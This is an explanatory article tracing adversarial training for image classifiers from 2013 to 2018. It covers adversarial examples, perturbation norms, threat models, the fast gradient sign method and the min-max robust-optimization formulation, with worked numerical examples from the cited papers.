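# Adversarial training from 2013 to 2018: from augmenting data with adversarial examples to the min-max formulation

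## What are adversarial examples, and how is resistance to them measured?

Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has deliberately altered to mislead a machine-learning classifier. Adversarial training is a method for making the classifier give correct answers even on these inputs. Most of the research concerns images, where the alteration can be too faint for a person to notice. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018), the notes to an MIT lecture, shows a photograph of a pig that a network labels an airliner once a little carefully chosen noise is added.

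Adversarial training developed between 2013 and 2018. The first papers added adversarial examples to the training data mainly to improve results on ordinary images, much as other researchers added shifted copies of their images. By 2017 the goal was to resist adversarial examples, and researchers treated adversarial training as the optimization problem of finding the network that performs best under the worst alteration an attacker is allowed to make.

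### Classifiers, losses and gradients

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. For an image, the input x is a list of numbers, one per pixel in greyscale and three per pixel in colour. Researchers usually scale these numbers from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright). An ordinary 8-bit image file has 256 brightness levels, so adjacent levels are 1/255 apart on this scale.

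A neural network classifier has many adjustable parameters, written together as θ. For each image, it computes a probability for every label and predicts the most probable one. A loss function L(θ, x, y) scores the output for image x against the true label y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the true label. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01.

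Ordinary training looks for the parameters that make the average loss over N training images as small as possible:

min over θ of (1/N) Σᵢ L(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ)

The gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, ∇θ L, lists for each parameter the rate at which the loss changes when that parameter rises slightly. Training computes this gradient on a small batch of images, moves every parameter a short step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats with the next batch.

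The same calculation also gives the gradient with respect to the input, ∇ₓ L, which has one slope for each pixel, with the parameters held fixed. Suppose an image has three pixels, x = (0.2, 0.5, 0.9), and the input gradient is (2, −1, 0.5). Adding the perturbation δ = (0.1, −0.2, 0) raises the loss by about 2 × 0.1 + (−1) × (−0.2) + 0.5 × 0 = 0.4. Subtracting it lowers the loss by about the same amount. These first-order estimates treat the loss as linear near x, and they become less reliable further from x.

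In their lecture notes, Mądry and colleagues describe an attacker as holding θ fixed and changing the image to raise the loss, whereas training changes θ to lower the loss on fixed images. They add that the success of such attacks should not be very surprising, because ordinary training minimizes an average loss that does not account for an adversary.

Three collections of labelled images recur in the experiments:

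- MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits in 10 classes, each 28×28 pixels (784 numbers), with 60,000 images for training.
- CIFAR-10, according to Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, contains 60,000 colour images of 32×32 pixels (3,072 numbers) in 10 classes, 50,000 of them for training and 10,000 for testing.
- ImageNet, in the version common in this research, contains photographs in 1,000 classes, of varying sizes that researchers usually crop or rescale to between 224×224 and 299×299 pixels.

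### What counts as an adversarial example

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term "adversarial example". *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defenses by several of the field's main researchers, gives a more formal definition. An altered input x′ is a valid adversarial example if it lies within a small distance ε of a natural input x and the model misclassifies it. The definition assumes that a change that small doesn't change the true class, so a picture of a pig remains a picture of a pig. Usage varies a little. Many papers also require the model to have classified the original correctly, and some count any change of predicted label.

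Adversarial perturbations can reduce a classifier's accuracy more than much larger random noise. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to MNIST digits with a standard deviation of 1, as large as the whole range from black to white. The digits became hardly readable, yet the classifier still labelled 51% of them correctly. Adversarial perturbations of around 0.06 on a comparable measure reduced accuracy to zero on the networks they were made for.

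Random testing is therefore a poor way to look for adversarial examples. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault. An attacker can instead search for failures by following the gradient.

### Measuring the size of a perturbation

"Small" needs a number, and the number depends on the norm, the rule for measuring the length of a perturbation. Three norms are common:

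- The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all the pixels.
- The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance: the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single pixel.

The table applies them to three perturbations of a three-pixel image.

| Perturbation | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, −0.2, 0) | 0.3 | 0.22 | 0.2 |
| (0, 0.3, 0) | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.3 |
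| (0.2, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.2 |

The first two perturbations are the same size under ℓ1, and the first and last are the same size under ℓ∞. An attacker with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.2 can use the last perturbation but not the one that changes a single pixel by 0.3.

The perturbation budget, ε, is the limit on the perturbation's size. The inputs within distance ε of the original form a norm ball around it. Under ℓ∞ this ball is a box, in which each pixel can change by at most ε, independently of the others. Attackers also have to produce a valid image, so if pixel values range from 0 to 1, a pixel at 0.9 with a budget of 0.2 can fall to 0.7 but rise only to 1.

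Most of the work on adversarial training from these years uses the ℓ∞ norm. A typical ε for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or eight brightness levels out of 255. This is a small change to any one pixel, but an attacker who changes all 3,072 numbers in an image by that amount makes a total change of about 96 under ℓ1 and about 1.7 under ℓ2. A value of ε is therefore meaningful only if the norm and the pixel scale are given.

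### What the attacker wants, knows and may do

Anyone who claims that a classifier is robust has to specify what kind of attacker it is robust against. This specification is called the threat model, and according to Carlini and colleagues it covers the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They regard it as part of the defense because without it no experiment could clearly contradict the claim.

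The attacker's goal may be to cause any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). In some applications, only one kind of error matters. For example, the makers of a malware detector worry about malicious programs that pass as harmless, but may not care about harmless programs flagged as malicious. For images, the attacker's capabilities are usually defined by the norm and the budget that limit the perturbation.

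Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model, including its parameters, and can compute the input gradient directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the parameters but may be able to submit inputs and see the predicted labels or probabilities. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the current terminology of the US standards institute NIST, also includes a gray-box category for cases in between, such as an attacker who knows a network's architecture but not its parameters.

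Even a black-box attacker knows something about the target model. Biggio and Roli (2017) point out in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, that anyone attacking an image classifier knows that its inputs are pixels and can guess from its task what kind of pictures it was trained on.

Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the defense works. They take this from cryptography, where the method is public and only a replaceable key stays secret. Robustness to white-box attackers implies robustness to black-box ones, but the reverse does not hold. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) write that the attacker should at least know the architecture and the training algorithm and be able to query the model. They also reject artificial limits on the attacker's computing power. If an attack works equally well against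 two defenses but takes ten seconds against one and one second against the other, the defense that takes longer to attack is no more robust.

Black-box attackers can also exploit the fact that an adversarial example made on one model often works against another, which is called transfer. Szegedy and colleagues tested this by splitting the MNIST training images in half. They trained two networks of different sizes on the first half and a third network, with the same design as the first, on the second half. Then they altered the test images until the first network misclassified every one.

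The second network, trained on the same images as the first, misclassified 26.2% of these altered images, while the third, trained on different images, misclassified 5.9%. Random noise of similar size produced an error rate of about 2.5%, close to the networks' normal rate. When the researchers enlarged the perturbations from about 0.06 to 0.1, the two networks' error rates rose to 98% and 43%, while noise of that size still produced an error rate under 3%.

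An attacker without access to a model can therefore train a substitute, use white-box access to the substitute to create adversarial examples, and submit them to the real target. Success is less certain than with direct access, and in this experiment it depended heavily on the size of the perturbation and how much the training data overlapped.

### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly whatever the attacker does within the threat model. For a norm ball, an image counts as a success only if the prediction is right at every point of the ball:

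robust accuracy = share of test pairs (x, y) for which f(x + δ) = y for every δ of size at most ε

The original image is itself a point of the ball, so robust accuracy can never be higher than clean accuracy.

Measuring clean accuracy takes one prediction per image. Robust accuracy is far harder to compute because the ball around each image contains too many points to check. For a single MNIST image, the ℓ∞ ball is a box with 2 to the power 784 corners. Researchers therefore use attacks to search for adversarial examples. Finding one proves that the model is not robust on that image, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists, because the attack may have been too weak.

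Suppose a network labels 9,000 of 10,000 test images correctly, for a clean accuracy of 90%. One attack finds adversarial examples for 3,000 of those 9,000, which lowers accuracy to 60%. A second attack also succeeds on 3,000, including 1,000 on which the first failed. Together the attacks succeed on 4,000 images, so robust accuracy is at most 50%. A third attack could lower this figure further, and adversarial examples may exist even if every further attack fails to find them. Guaranteeing robustness requires a mathematical proof that no perturbation in the ball changes the prediction, which researchers call certified robustness.

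Some papers instead put no limit on the size of the perturbation and report the average size of the smallest one that causes an error. Szegedy and colleagues did this in 2013, and their results show why robustness should be reported alongside accuracy on unaltered images. Of the MNIST classifiers they tested, a linear model with a very strong penalty on large weights required the largest perturbations, averaging 0.14, but it also misclassified 20% of the unaltered test images. A small neural network required perturbations averaging only 0.058 but misclassified 1.64% of the unaltered images.

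Biggio and Roli recommend plotting accuracy against the strength of the attack, because the classifier that is most accurate on unperturbed inputs may do worse than others as the attack gets stronger. Accuracy on unperturbed inputs still conflicts with accuracy under attack, and Vassilev and colleagues describe the design of models that achieve both as an open problem.

### Earlier work and a short timeline

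Research on classifiers under attack is older than deep learning. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) treated spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary who edits messages to get past it. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) used gradients to evade support vector machines (an older type of classifier) and small neural networks. Their main test used malicious PDF files.

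The main steps from there to 2018 were these:

- 2013: Szegedy and colleagues found adversarial examples for deep image networks with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimization algorithm, and tried adding such examples to the training data.
- 2014: Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a one-step attack cheap enough to use throughout training.
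- 2015: Several groups wrote adversarial training as a min-max problem, in which the network minimizes the loss that an attacker maximizes.
- 2016: Researchers took adversarial training from small datasets to ImageNet.
- 2017: Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the min-max problem at the centre of their work and used projected gradient descent (PGD), a multi-step attack, for the attacker's part.
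- 2018: Athalye, Carlini and Wagner re-examined recently published defenses and demonstrated attacks on seven of them.

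## How did the first papers train on adversarial examples?

Training on adversarial examples began as a side experiment in Szegedy and colleagues' 2013 paper, "Intriguing properties of neural networks." They described it briefly, called the results preliminary, and gave more space to the problem of finding the examples.

### The search for the smallest perturbation

Szegedy and colleagues took an image x and chose a wrong label l. They then looked for the perturbation r that solves this problem:

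minimize ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1

The solution gives the nearest valid image that the classifier f labels l. The problem is hard to solve directly, partly because a label jumps from one value to another and has no slope for an algorithm to follow. The researchers therefore replaced the condition on the label with the loss for l, which falls gradually as the network comes to favour that label:

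minimize c‖r‖ + L(θ, x + r, l), with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1

The constant c sets how heavily the objective penalizes distortion. If c is too high, the perturbation is too small to change the label, and if it is too low, the label changes but the perturbation is larger than necessary. The researchers therefore solved the problem for a series of values of c (a line search) to find the smallest distortion that still succeeded. For each value they used box-constrained L-BFGS, which keeps every variable between fixed limits. This method would find the exact minimum if the loss were convex (shaped like a bowl, with no false low points), but a neural network's loss is not convex, so the result is an approximation.

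Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, describe a version of the search step by step. In their version, the constant multiplies the loss instead of the distortion, so low values favour small perturbations. They start with a tiny constant and double it until the network gives the wrong label. Then they repeatedly test the midpoint between the highest value that failed and the lowest that worked. Each test is a separate L-BFGS run of up to 150 iterations, so a search over ten values could take 1,500 iterations for one image. Ordinary training, by comparison, computes one gradient per image in each pass through the data.

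The search was slow, but Szegedy and colleagues found a close adversarial example for every image they tried, on every network they studied.

### A pool of examples that changes with the network

Networks were commonly trained on shifted or otherwise deformed copies of images. Szegedy and colleagues thought this was inefficient, because the copies are highly correlated and come from the same distribution throughout training, whatever the network has already learned. They wanted to choose inputs that targeted the network's current weaknesses.

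"Intriguing properties of neural networks" compared training on adversarial examples to hard-negative mining, a technique from computer vision. Researchers train a model, find training examples where it gives the right answer a low probability, and train again on a set that emphasizes those examples. The paper's L-BFGS search differs in that it creates new hard examples close to any image instead of selecting from existing images.

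The experiment used a small MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 units each. The researchers mixed a pool of adversarial examples into the original training data and continually replaced a random part of it with new ones. This kept the pool up to date, since examples that fooled the network early in training might not fool it later.

They compared the result with two standard kinds of regularization, the general name for techniques that help a network do well on new data instead of merely fitting its training data. Weight decay penalizes large weights. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training. A network of this size reached these error rates on ordinary test images:

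| Training | Test error |
|---|---|
| Weight decay alone | 1.6% |
| Dropout, carefully applied | about 1.3% |
| Weight decay and adversarial examples, no dropout | below 1.2% |

MNIST has 10,000 test images, so the gain over weight decay was at least 40 digits, and the gain over dropout was around 10.

The error fell only when the researchers made adversarial examples for the outputs of the hidden layers as well as for the images, and trained the layers above each hidden layer on its examples. They kept a separate pool for each layer and alternated between them. In their early observations, examples for the higher layers were significantly more useful than examples for the input or the lower layers.

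An attacker who supplies images can't set the output of a hidden layer directly, so this training did not simulate a realistic attack. The researchers judged the method by its effect on ordinary test error and gave no figure for how well the trained network resisted new adversarial examples.

### The linear explanation

A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples arise because deep networks are too linear, and this explanation led to a way of making the examples with much less computation. Szegedy and colleagues had suggested that adversarial examples lie in improbable "pockets" that are nonetheless close to almost every image, much as there is a rational number close to every real number. Other early explanations blamed the extreme non-linearity of deep networks.

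Consider a linear model that multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results to get a score, w·x. A perturbation η changes the score by w·η. If no pixel can change by more than ε, the attacker gets the largest increase by raising every pixel with a positive weight by ε and lowering every pixel with a negative weight by ε:

η = ε sign(w)

With n pixels and an average weight size of m, the score rises by εmn. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, an average weight size of 0.1 and an ε of 0.25, the shift is

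0.25 × 0.1 × 784 = 19.6

This ignores the limits at 0 and 1 on each pixel. If the model turns scores into probabilities with the usual logistic function, a score of 10 for a digit means a probability of 0.99995 for the correct class. An attacker who pushes in the opposite direction lowers the score to −9.6 and the probability to about 0.00007.

Random noise of the same size shifts the output far less because its effects mostly cancel. If every weight has size 0.1 and each of the 784 pixels moves up or down by 0.25 at random, the typical shift is 0.25 × 0.1 × √784 = 0.7, which is 28 times smaller than the adversarial shift.

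Goodfellow and colleagues tested a linear model, a logistic regression that distinguishes 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% on adversarial examples with ε = 0.25. They argued that the same reasoning extends to deep networks, because designers choose nearly linear components to make training easier.

The linear explanation could also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. If different networks learn roughly the same linear function, they should make the same mistakes. The researchers made adversarial examples on a deep network and tested them on a simple linear classifier. When both models were wrong, they gave the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. In the same comparison, a radial basis function network, a strongly non-linear model that responds mainly to inputs near stored reference points, matched the deep network's label only 54.3% of the time.

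Tanay and Griffin (2016) disputed the argument in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. They pointed out that the ordinary score w·x also grows with the number of pixels, so the perturbation's effect doesn't grow relative to the score. To test this, they enlarged MNIST 3s and 7s from 28×28 to 200×200 pixels and trained a linear classifier on each version. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%, and both needed a perturbation of about 0.16 per pixel to misclassify 99% of the digits, although the larger images had over 50 times as many pixels.

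Tanay and Griffin also built a linear problem with no adversarial examples. Each image was half random noise and half solid black or solid white, and the classifier had to tell black from white. It learned to ignore the noise, so an attacker could change its answer only by visibly changing the solid half from black to white or the reverse. They proposed that adversarial examples arise when the boundary between two classes tilts until it lies close to the data, which can happen along directions where the data hardly vary.

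These results count against the idea that linearity and a large number of pixels are enough to produce adversarial examples. They matter less for the attack that Goodfellow and colleagues based on the idea, because the attack only needs the loss to be roughly linear over a short distance. Gorton and Lewis (2025) write in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that there is no consensus on what causes adversarial examples. They propose that networks become vulnerable by packing more features into a layer than it has dimensions. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) builds on that proposal but still describes the origins of adversarial examples as an open area of research.

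### The fast gradient sign method

A deep network has no single weight for each pixel, but the input gradient plays the same role near a given image. For a small perturbation δ,

L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + δ · ∇ₓL(θ, x, y)

The first term on the right doesn't depend on δ. In the second, each pixel contributes its own change multiplied by its own slope, so the attacker can choose the best change for each pixel separately. When the limit is ε per pixel, the best choice is to move every pixel by the full ε in the direction of its slope:

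δ = ε sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

This is the fast gradient sign method. For the earlier three-pixel image, (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) with input gradient (2, −1, 0.5), an ε of 0.1 gives the perturbation (0.1, −0.1, 0.1). The new image is (0.3, 0.4, 1.0), and the loss rises by about 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.35. No other perturbation within the limit raises the loss more, to first order. The sizes of the slopes affect how much the loss rises but not how far each pixel moves.

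The fast gradient sign method finds the worst perturbation exactly for logistic regression and approximates it for a deep network. It needs only one gradient computation, while the L-BFGS search needs hundreds or more. Goodfellow and colleagues limited the change per pixel because they reasoned that a classifier should ignore changes finer than the precision of a digital image.

The approximation was good enough to make the networks of the time misclassify images. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, a maxout network (whose units each output the largest of several linear functions) misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. An ε of 0.25 is large, but MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white and people can still read the digits. On ImageNet, a change of about one brightness level per pixel (1/255) made GoogLeNet label a panda as a gibbon.

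### Training on clean and adversarial images together

Since the attack was so cheap, Goodfellow and colleagues could run it at every step of training. They replaced the ordinary loss with an equal mixture of the loss on the clean image and the loss on its adversarial version:

½ L(θ, x, y) + ½ L(θ, x + ε sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)), y)

At each step, the training program computes the input gradient for a batch of images, makes an adversarial copy of each image with the same label, and updates the parameters to lower the average loss on originals and copies. It makes every adversarial example for the current network, so it doesn't need a pool of them. The researchers weighted the two losses equally as a first guess and didn't try other weightings.

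"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" (2014) applied adversarial training to maxout networks that already used dropout. The networks received each MNIST image as a list of pixel values, with no information about which pixels were neighbours. Adversarial training lowered the test error from 0.94% to 0.84%.

The researchers then increased the number of units per layer from 240 to 1,600. Without adversarial training, the larger network overfitted slightly and had an error of 1.14%. With adversarial training, the error on clean held-out images levelled off, so they used the error on adversarial versions of those images to decide when to stop training. Four of five runs reached an error of 0.77% and the fifth reached 0.83%. The average of 0.782% was the best result reported for this version of MNIST, although it was statistically indistinguishable from the 0.79% of an earlier method.

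The improvement in accuracy on adversarial examples was much larger. The table gives error rates on FGSM examples for maxout networks with different training:

| Training | Error on FGSM examples |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.4% |
| With random noise of +ε or −ε on each pixel | 86.2% |
| With random noise between −ε and +ε on each pixel | 90.4% |
| With FGSM examples | 17.9% |

The two noise experiments were controls to test whether the benefit came from the direction of the perturbations or just from training on altered images. Noise made almost no difference. Random noise doesn't change a linear score on average, and it sometimes makes an image easier to classify. Goodfellow and colleagues compared adversarial training to selecting only the hardest noisy versions of an image.

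The trained network was still far from secure. When it misclassified an adversarial example, its average confidence was 81.4%. The 17.9% error rate was also measured only against the one-step attack used in training, and stronger attacks later defeated networks trained this way.

The experiments with hidden layers gave different results from those in 2013. Szegedy and colleagues had used sigmoid units, whose outputs are bounded. Goodfellow and colleagues mostly used units with unbounded outputs, and found that the networks learned to make their hidden outputs very large, which made a perturbation of fixed size insignificant. For these networks, perturbing the image usually worked better, and it was also closer to what an attacker can do.

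### Regularization as the main aim

In their abstract, Goodfellow and colleagues mention only one benefit of adversarial training, which is lower test error on MNIST. In their closing summary, they say that it can regularize a network even further than dropout. They report the drop in error on adversarial examples, from 89.4% to 17.9%, in the body of the paper, after remarking that the model "also became somewhat resistant to adversarial examples".

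They also compared the method with an existing regularizer. For logistic regression with labels y of +1 or −1 and a constant term b, the loss under the worst perturbation has an exact formula:

log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b)))

The margin, y(w·x + b), is positive when the prediction is correct. The attacker reduces it by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. L1 weight decay penalizes the same sum, but adds the penalty to the loss. Adversarial training instead subtracts it from the margin before computing the loss, so the penalty fades once the model classifies an example correctly by a wide margin.

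Adversarial training with ε = 0.25 worked well on maxout networks. But weight decay on the first layer, with a coefficient of just 0.0025, left the network stuck at over 5% error on its training data. Smaller coefficients let the network train but brought no benefit.

The 2014 paper already contains the later, security-minded view of adversarial training. Goodfellow and colleagues write that the procedure can be seen as minimizing the worst-case error on data that an adversary perturbs, or as learning to play an adversarial game. In 2015 several groups turned this description into an explicit min-max objective.

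The 2014 paper also noted that the training algorithm in this game gets no information about how the attacker will respond to a change in the parameters, because the sign function is flat except where it jumps. The researchers tried smoother attacks that avoid this problem, but dropped them because training on them regularized the network less well.

*Improving Back-Propagation by Adding an Adversarial Gradient* (2015) also set out to show that adversarial training could regularize a network without dropout or other common aids. In his 2016 Berkeley lecture, *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training*, Goodfellow promised to explain how adversarial examples can improve machine learning "even when there is no adversary". He also wrote in the slides that adversarially trained networks had the best record of any machine-learning model against adversarial examples, so by then adversarial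 training had two aims, regularization and robustness.

Some researchers still use the method to improve ordinary accuracy. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) reports better results on unaltered recordings for both network designs tested.

### Two other ways to make a network less sensitive

Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, were interested in robustness itself. They first tried to clean the images before classification with an autoencoder, a network that reconstructs its input. It removed at least 90% of the errors that adversarial examples caused on MNIST. However, an attacker can target the autoencoder and the classifier as a single network. Under this attack, the autoencoder made one small classifier easier to fool, reducing the average distortion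 needed from 0.084 to 0.049.

They next trained a Deep Contractive Network, which adds a penalty on how strongly each layer's output responds to small changes in its input. The penalty raised the distortion needed to fool the same classifier from 0.084 to 0.107, while the error on clean digits rose from 1.8% to 2.3%.

Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, returned to regularization. Their method looks for the perturbation that most changes the network's own output, whatever the true label is:

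r = the perturbation with ‖r‖₂ ≤ ε that maximizes KL[p(y | x) ‖ p(y | x + r)]

Here p(y | x) is the set of probabilities that the network assigns to the labels, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. Training penalizes this difference so that the network assigns similar probabilities for x and x + r.

A single gradient step from the original image can't find this perturbation, because the divergence is at its minimum of zero there, so its gradient is zero too. Miyato and colleagues instead move a very short distance in a random direction, compute the gradient at that point, and use the gradient's direction for the perturbation.

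The method's main advantage is that it doesn't need labels, so it can also learn from unlabelled images. With 100 labelled MNIST digits and the rest of the training images unlabelled, it reached a test error of 2.33%, compared with 21.98% for an ordinary network trained on the labelled digits alone.

Miyato and colleagues also compared several methods using all the MNIST labels:

| Training | Test error |
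|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.11% |
| Random perturbations | 0.843% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ limit | 0.788% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ2 limit | 0.708% |
| Virtual adversarial training | 0.637% |

Training with random perturbations reduced ordinary test error about four-fifths as much as adversarial training with an ℓ∞ limit did, although the random perturbations were larger than those in the ℓ2 methods. In Goodfellow and colleagues' control experiments, training with random noise gave almost no protection against FGSM. A method can therefore reduce ordinary test error nearly as much as adversarial training does and still give almost no protection against an attacker.

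## Who wrote down the min-max objective before 2017, and what was missing?

By the end of 2015, three groups had written adversarial training as an explicit min-max problem. Goodfellow and colleagues had described it in words a year earlier, as minimizing the worst-case error. In the notation used so far, the three objectives all amount to this:

min over θ of Σᵢ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ)

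In the inner maximization, the parameters θ are fixed and the attacker chooses a perturbation δᵢ for each training image to maximize the loss. The outer minimization finds the θ that minimizes the sum of these worst-case losses.

All three groups replaced the inner maximization with a single gradient step, and none of them tested its networks against a multi-step attack.

### Where the objective came from

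Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, took the objective from robust optimization, a branch of optimization theory for problems with uncertain data. For example, a planner who doesn't know next year's prices can list the possible prices and choose the plan that costs least under the worst of them. The list is called an uncertainty set. Shaham and colleagues gave each training image its own uncertainty set, usually a norm ball around the image, and trained the network on the worst point in each set.

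Robust optimization has close links to regularization. Shaham and colleagues cite a known result about fitting a linear model with coefficients w to a table of data A and targets b. If an adversary can change the table by a total of up to γ, the best worst-case fit is the same as an ordinary fit with a penalty on large coefficients:

min over w of max over ‖Δ‖ ≤ γ of ‖(A + Δ)w − b‖₂ = min over w of ‖Aw − b‖₂ + γ‖w‖₂

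The same min-max problem can therefore describe either a defense or a regularizer, and the 2015 papers used it for both.

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Learning with a Strong Adversary*, were more interested in robustness. They objected that earlier methods of adversarial training were heuristics, with no analysis showing that they produced robust classifiers. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the sum in their objective is the number of training images that an attacker can make the network misclassify. In practice they used cross-entropy, which is smooth enough to train on.

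The third group, Lyu, Huang and Liang, wrote the same objective with a choice of norms in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (2015) and turned it into a penalty on the input gradient.

None of the three groups has a clear claim to the idea. Lyu and colleagues attribute the worst-case perturbation to Goodfellow and colleagues (2014), and Shaham and colleagues say they are trying to make the 2014 paper's min-max interpretation rigorous. The first draft of *Learning with Adversary*, by Huang, Xu and colleagues, is dated 10 November 2015 and doesn't mention that interpretation. The revised version does, but adds that the 2014 paper emphasized regularization, particularly for logistic regression.

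In 2017, Mądry and colleagues traced such formulations to the statistician Abraham Wald, whose papers on the subject date from 1939 onward, and did not claim to have invented the objective. The slides for their talk on the work, *Adversarial Robustness via Optimization Lens*, cite Huang's and Shaham's papers on the same slide as the objective.

### Why training can hold the attack fixed

Training on the worst-case loss requires the gradient of that loss with respect to the parameters. This looks difficult to compute, because changing the parameters also changes which perturbation is worst. Goodfellow and colleagues had noted in 2014 that their training algorithm had no information about how the attacker would respond.

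Huang and colleagues proved that the algorithm doesn't need this information if the attacker has found the true maximum. Let L(v) be the maximum of h(u, v) over u, and let u* be the value of u that achieves it at v₀. Then

∂L/∂v (v₀) = ∂h/∂v (u*, v₀)

The derivative of the maximum is the derivative at the maximizer, with the maximizer held fixed. The proof assumes that L can't change faster than some fixed rate, and the result can fail only on a set of points of measure zero.

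For example, let the loss be h(u, v) = 2uv − u², where v stands for the network's parameters and u for the attack. The best attack is u = v, so the worst-case loss is v², which has a slope of 6 at v = 3. If the attack stays fixed at u = 3, the loss is 6v − 9, whose slope is also 6. But if the attacker stops early at u = 1, the loss is 2v − 1, whose slope is only 2.

A training program can find the worst perturbation, treat the altered image as ordinary data, and update the parameters as usual. Mądry and colleagues later justified this procedure with Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimization. But the justification depends on finding the worst perturbation, which Huang and colleagues only approximated.

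### One step for the attacker

Huang and colleagues approximated the network's probability for the true label as a linear function of the image. The perturbation that lowers this approximation most is easy to calculate. Under an ℓ2 limit it points along the input gradient of the loss and has length ε:

δ = ε ∇ₓL / ‖∇ₓL‖₂

Under an ℓ∞ limit, the same calculation gives FGSM. Shaham and colleagues and Lyu and colleagues reached the same formulas by linearizing the loss itself. For the earlier three-pixel image, with input gradient (2, −1, 0.5) and ε = 0.1, the best single steps are:

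| Limit | Perturbation | Estimated rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) | 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.35 |
| ℓ2 | (0.087, −0.044, 0.022) | 0.1 × 2.29 = 0.23 |
| ℓ1 | (0.1, 0, 0) | 0.1 × 2 = 0.20 |

The ℓ1 attack puts the whole perturbation on the pixel where the loss changes fastest. Shaham and colleagues found MNIST digits that a network misclassified after this one-pixel change.

In each row, the loss rises by ε times a norm of the gradient: the sum of the absolute slopes for ℓ∞, the straight-line length for ℓ2, and the largest slope for ℓ1. This is how Lyu and colleagues turned the min-max problem into a gradient penalty:

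min over θ of L(θ, x, y) + ε‖∇ₓL(θ, x, y)‖

They preferred the ℓ2 version because it penalizes the gradient equally in every direction.

The three groups gave similar reasons for stopping at one step. Lyu and colleagues called the full problem difficult in general because it isn't convex. Shaham and colleagues wrote that finding the exact worst perturbation is intractable in general, and they considered it impractical to run a full optimization for every image at every update. Their algorithm alternates one ascent step, which alters the images in a batch, with one descent step, which updates the parameters on the altered images. They expected this to take about twice as long as ordinary training. They mention L-BFGS and projected gradient descent as general ways to solve the inner problem, but used neither in their experiments.

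In October 2015, Nøkland's *Improving Back-Propagation by Adding an Adversarial Gradient* (2015) had proposed almost the same procedure, apart from the choice of norm, but without a min-max objective. Nøkland trained only on FGSM versions of the training images, which made each pass through the data take about 70% longer. In their first draft, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the two procedures are very similar and say that the groups worked independently.

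Huang and colleagues also compared their loss with two earlier ones. Let p be the network's probabilities for the original image, p̃ its probabilities for the altered image, and y the true label, written as a probability of 1 for one class. Cross-entropy is then the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(y ‖ p), and the three losses are:

- Huang and colleagues: KL(y ‖ p̃)
- Goodfellow and colleagues: ½ KL(y ‖ p) + ½ KL(y ‖ p̃)
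- Miyato and colleagues: KL(y ‖ p) + KL(p ‖ p̃)

Only the first is a pure worst-case loss. The other two also reward accuracy on the original image.

### How robust were the networks?

Huang and colleagues attacked each network with perturbations made for that network. Nøkland had tested with examples made on a separate, ordinarily trained network, and at ε = 0.25 Nøkland's training reduced the error on them from 22% to 4%. In their first draft, Huang and colleagues criticized this kind of test and wrote that examples made for the current classifier would have been more convincing.

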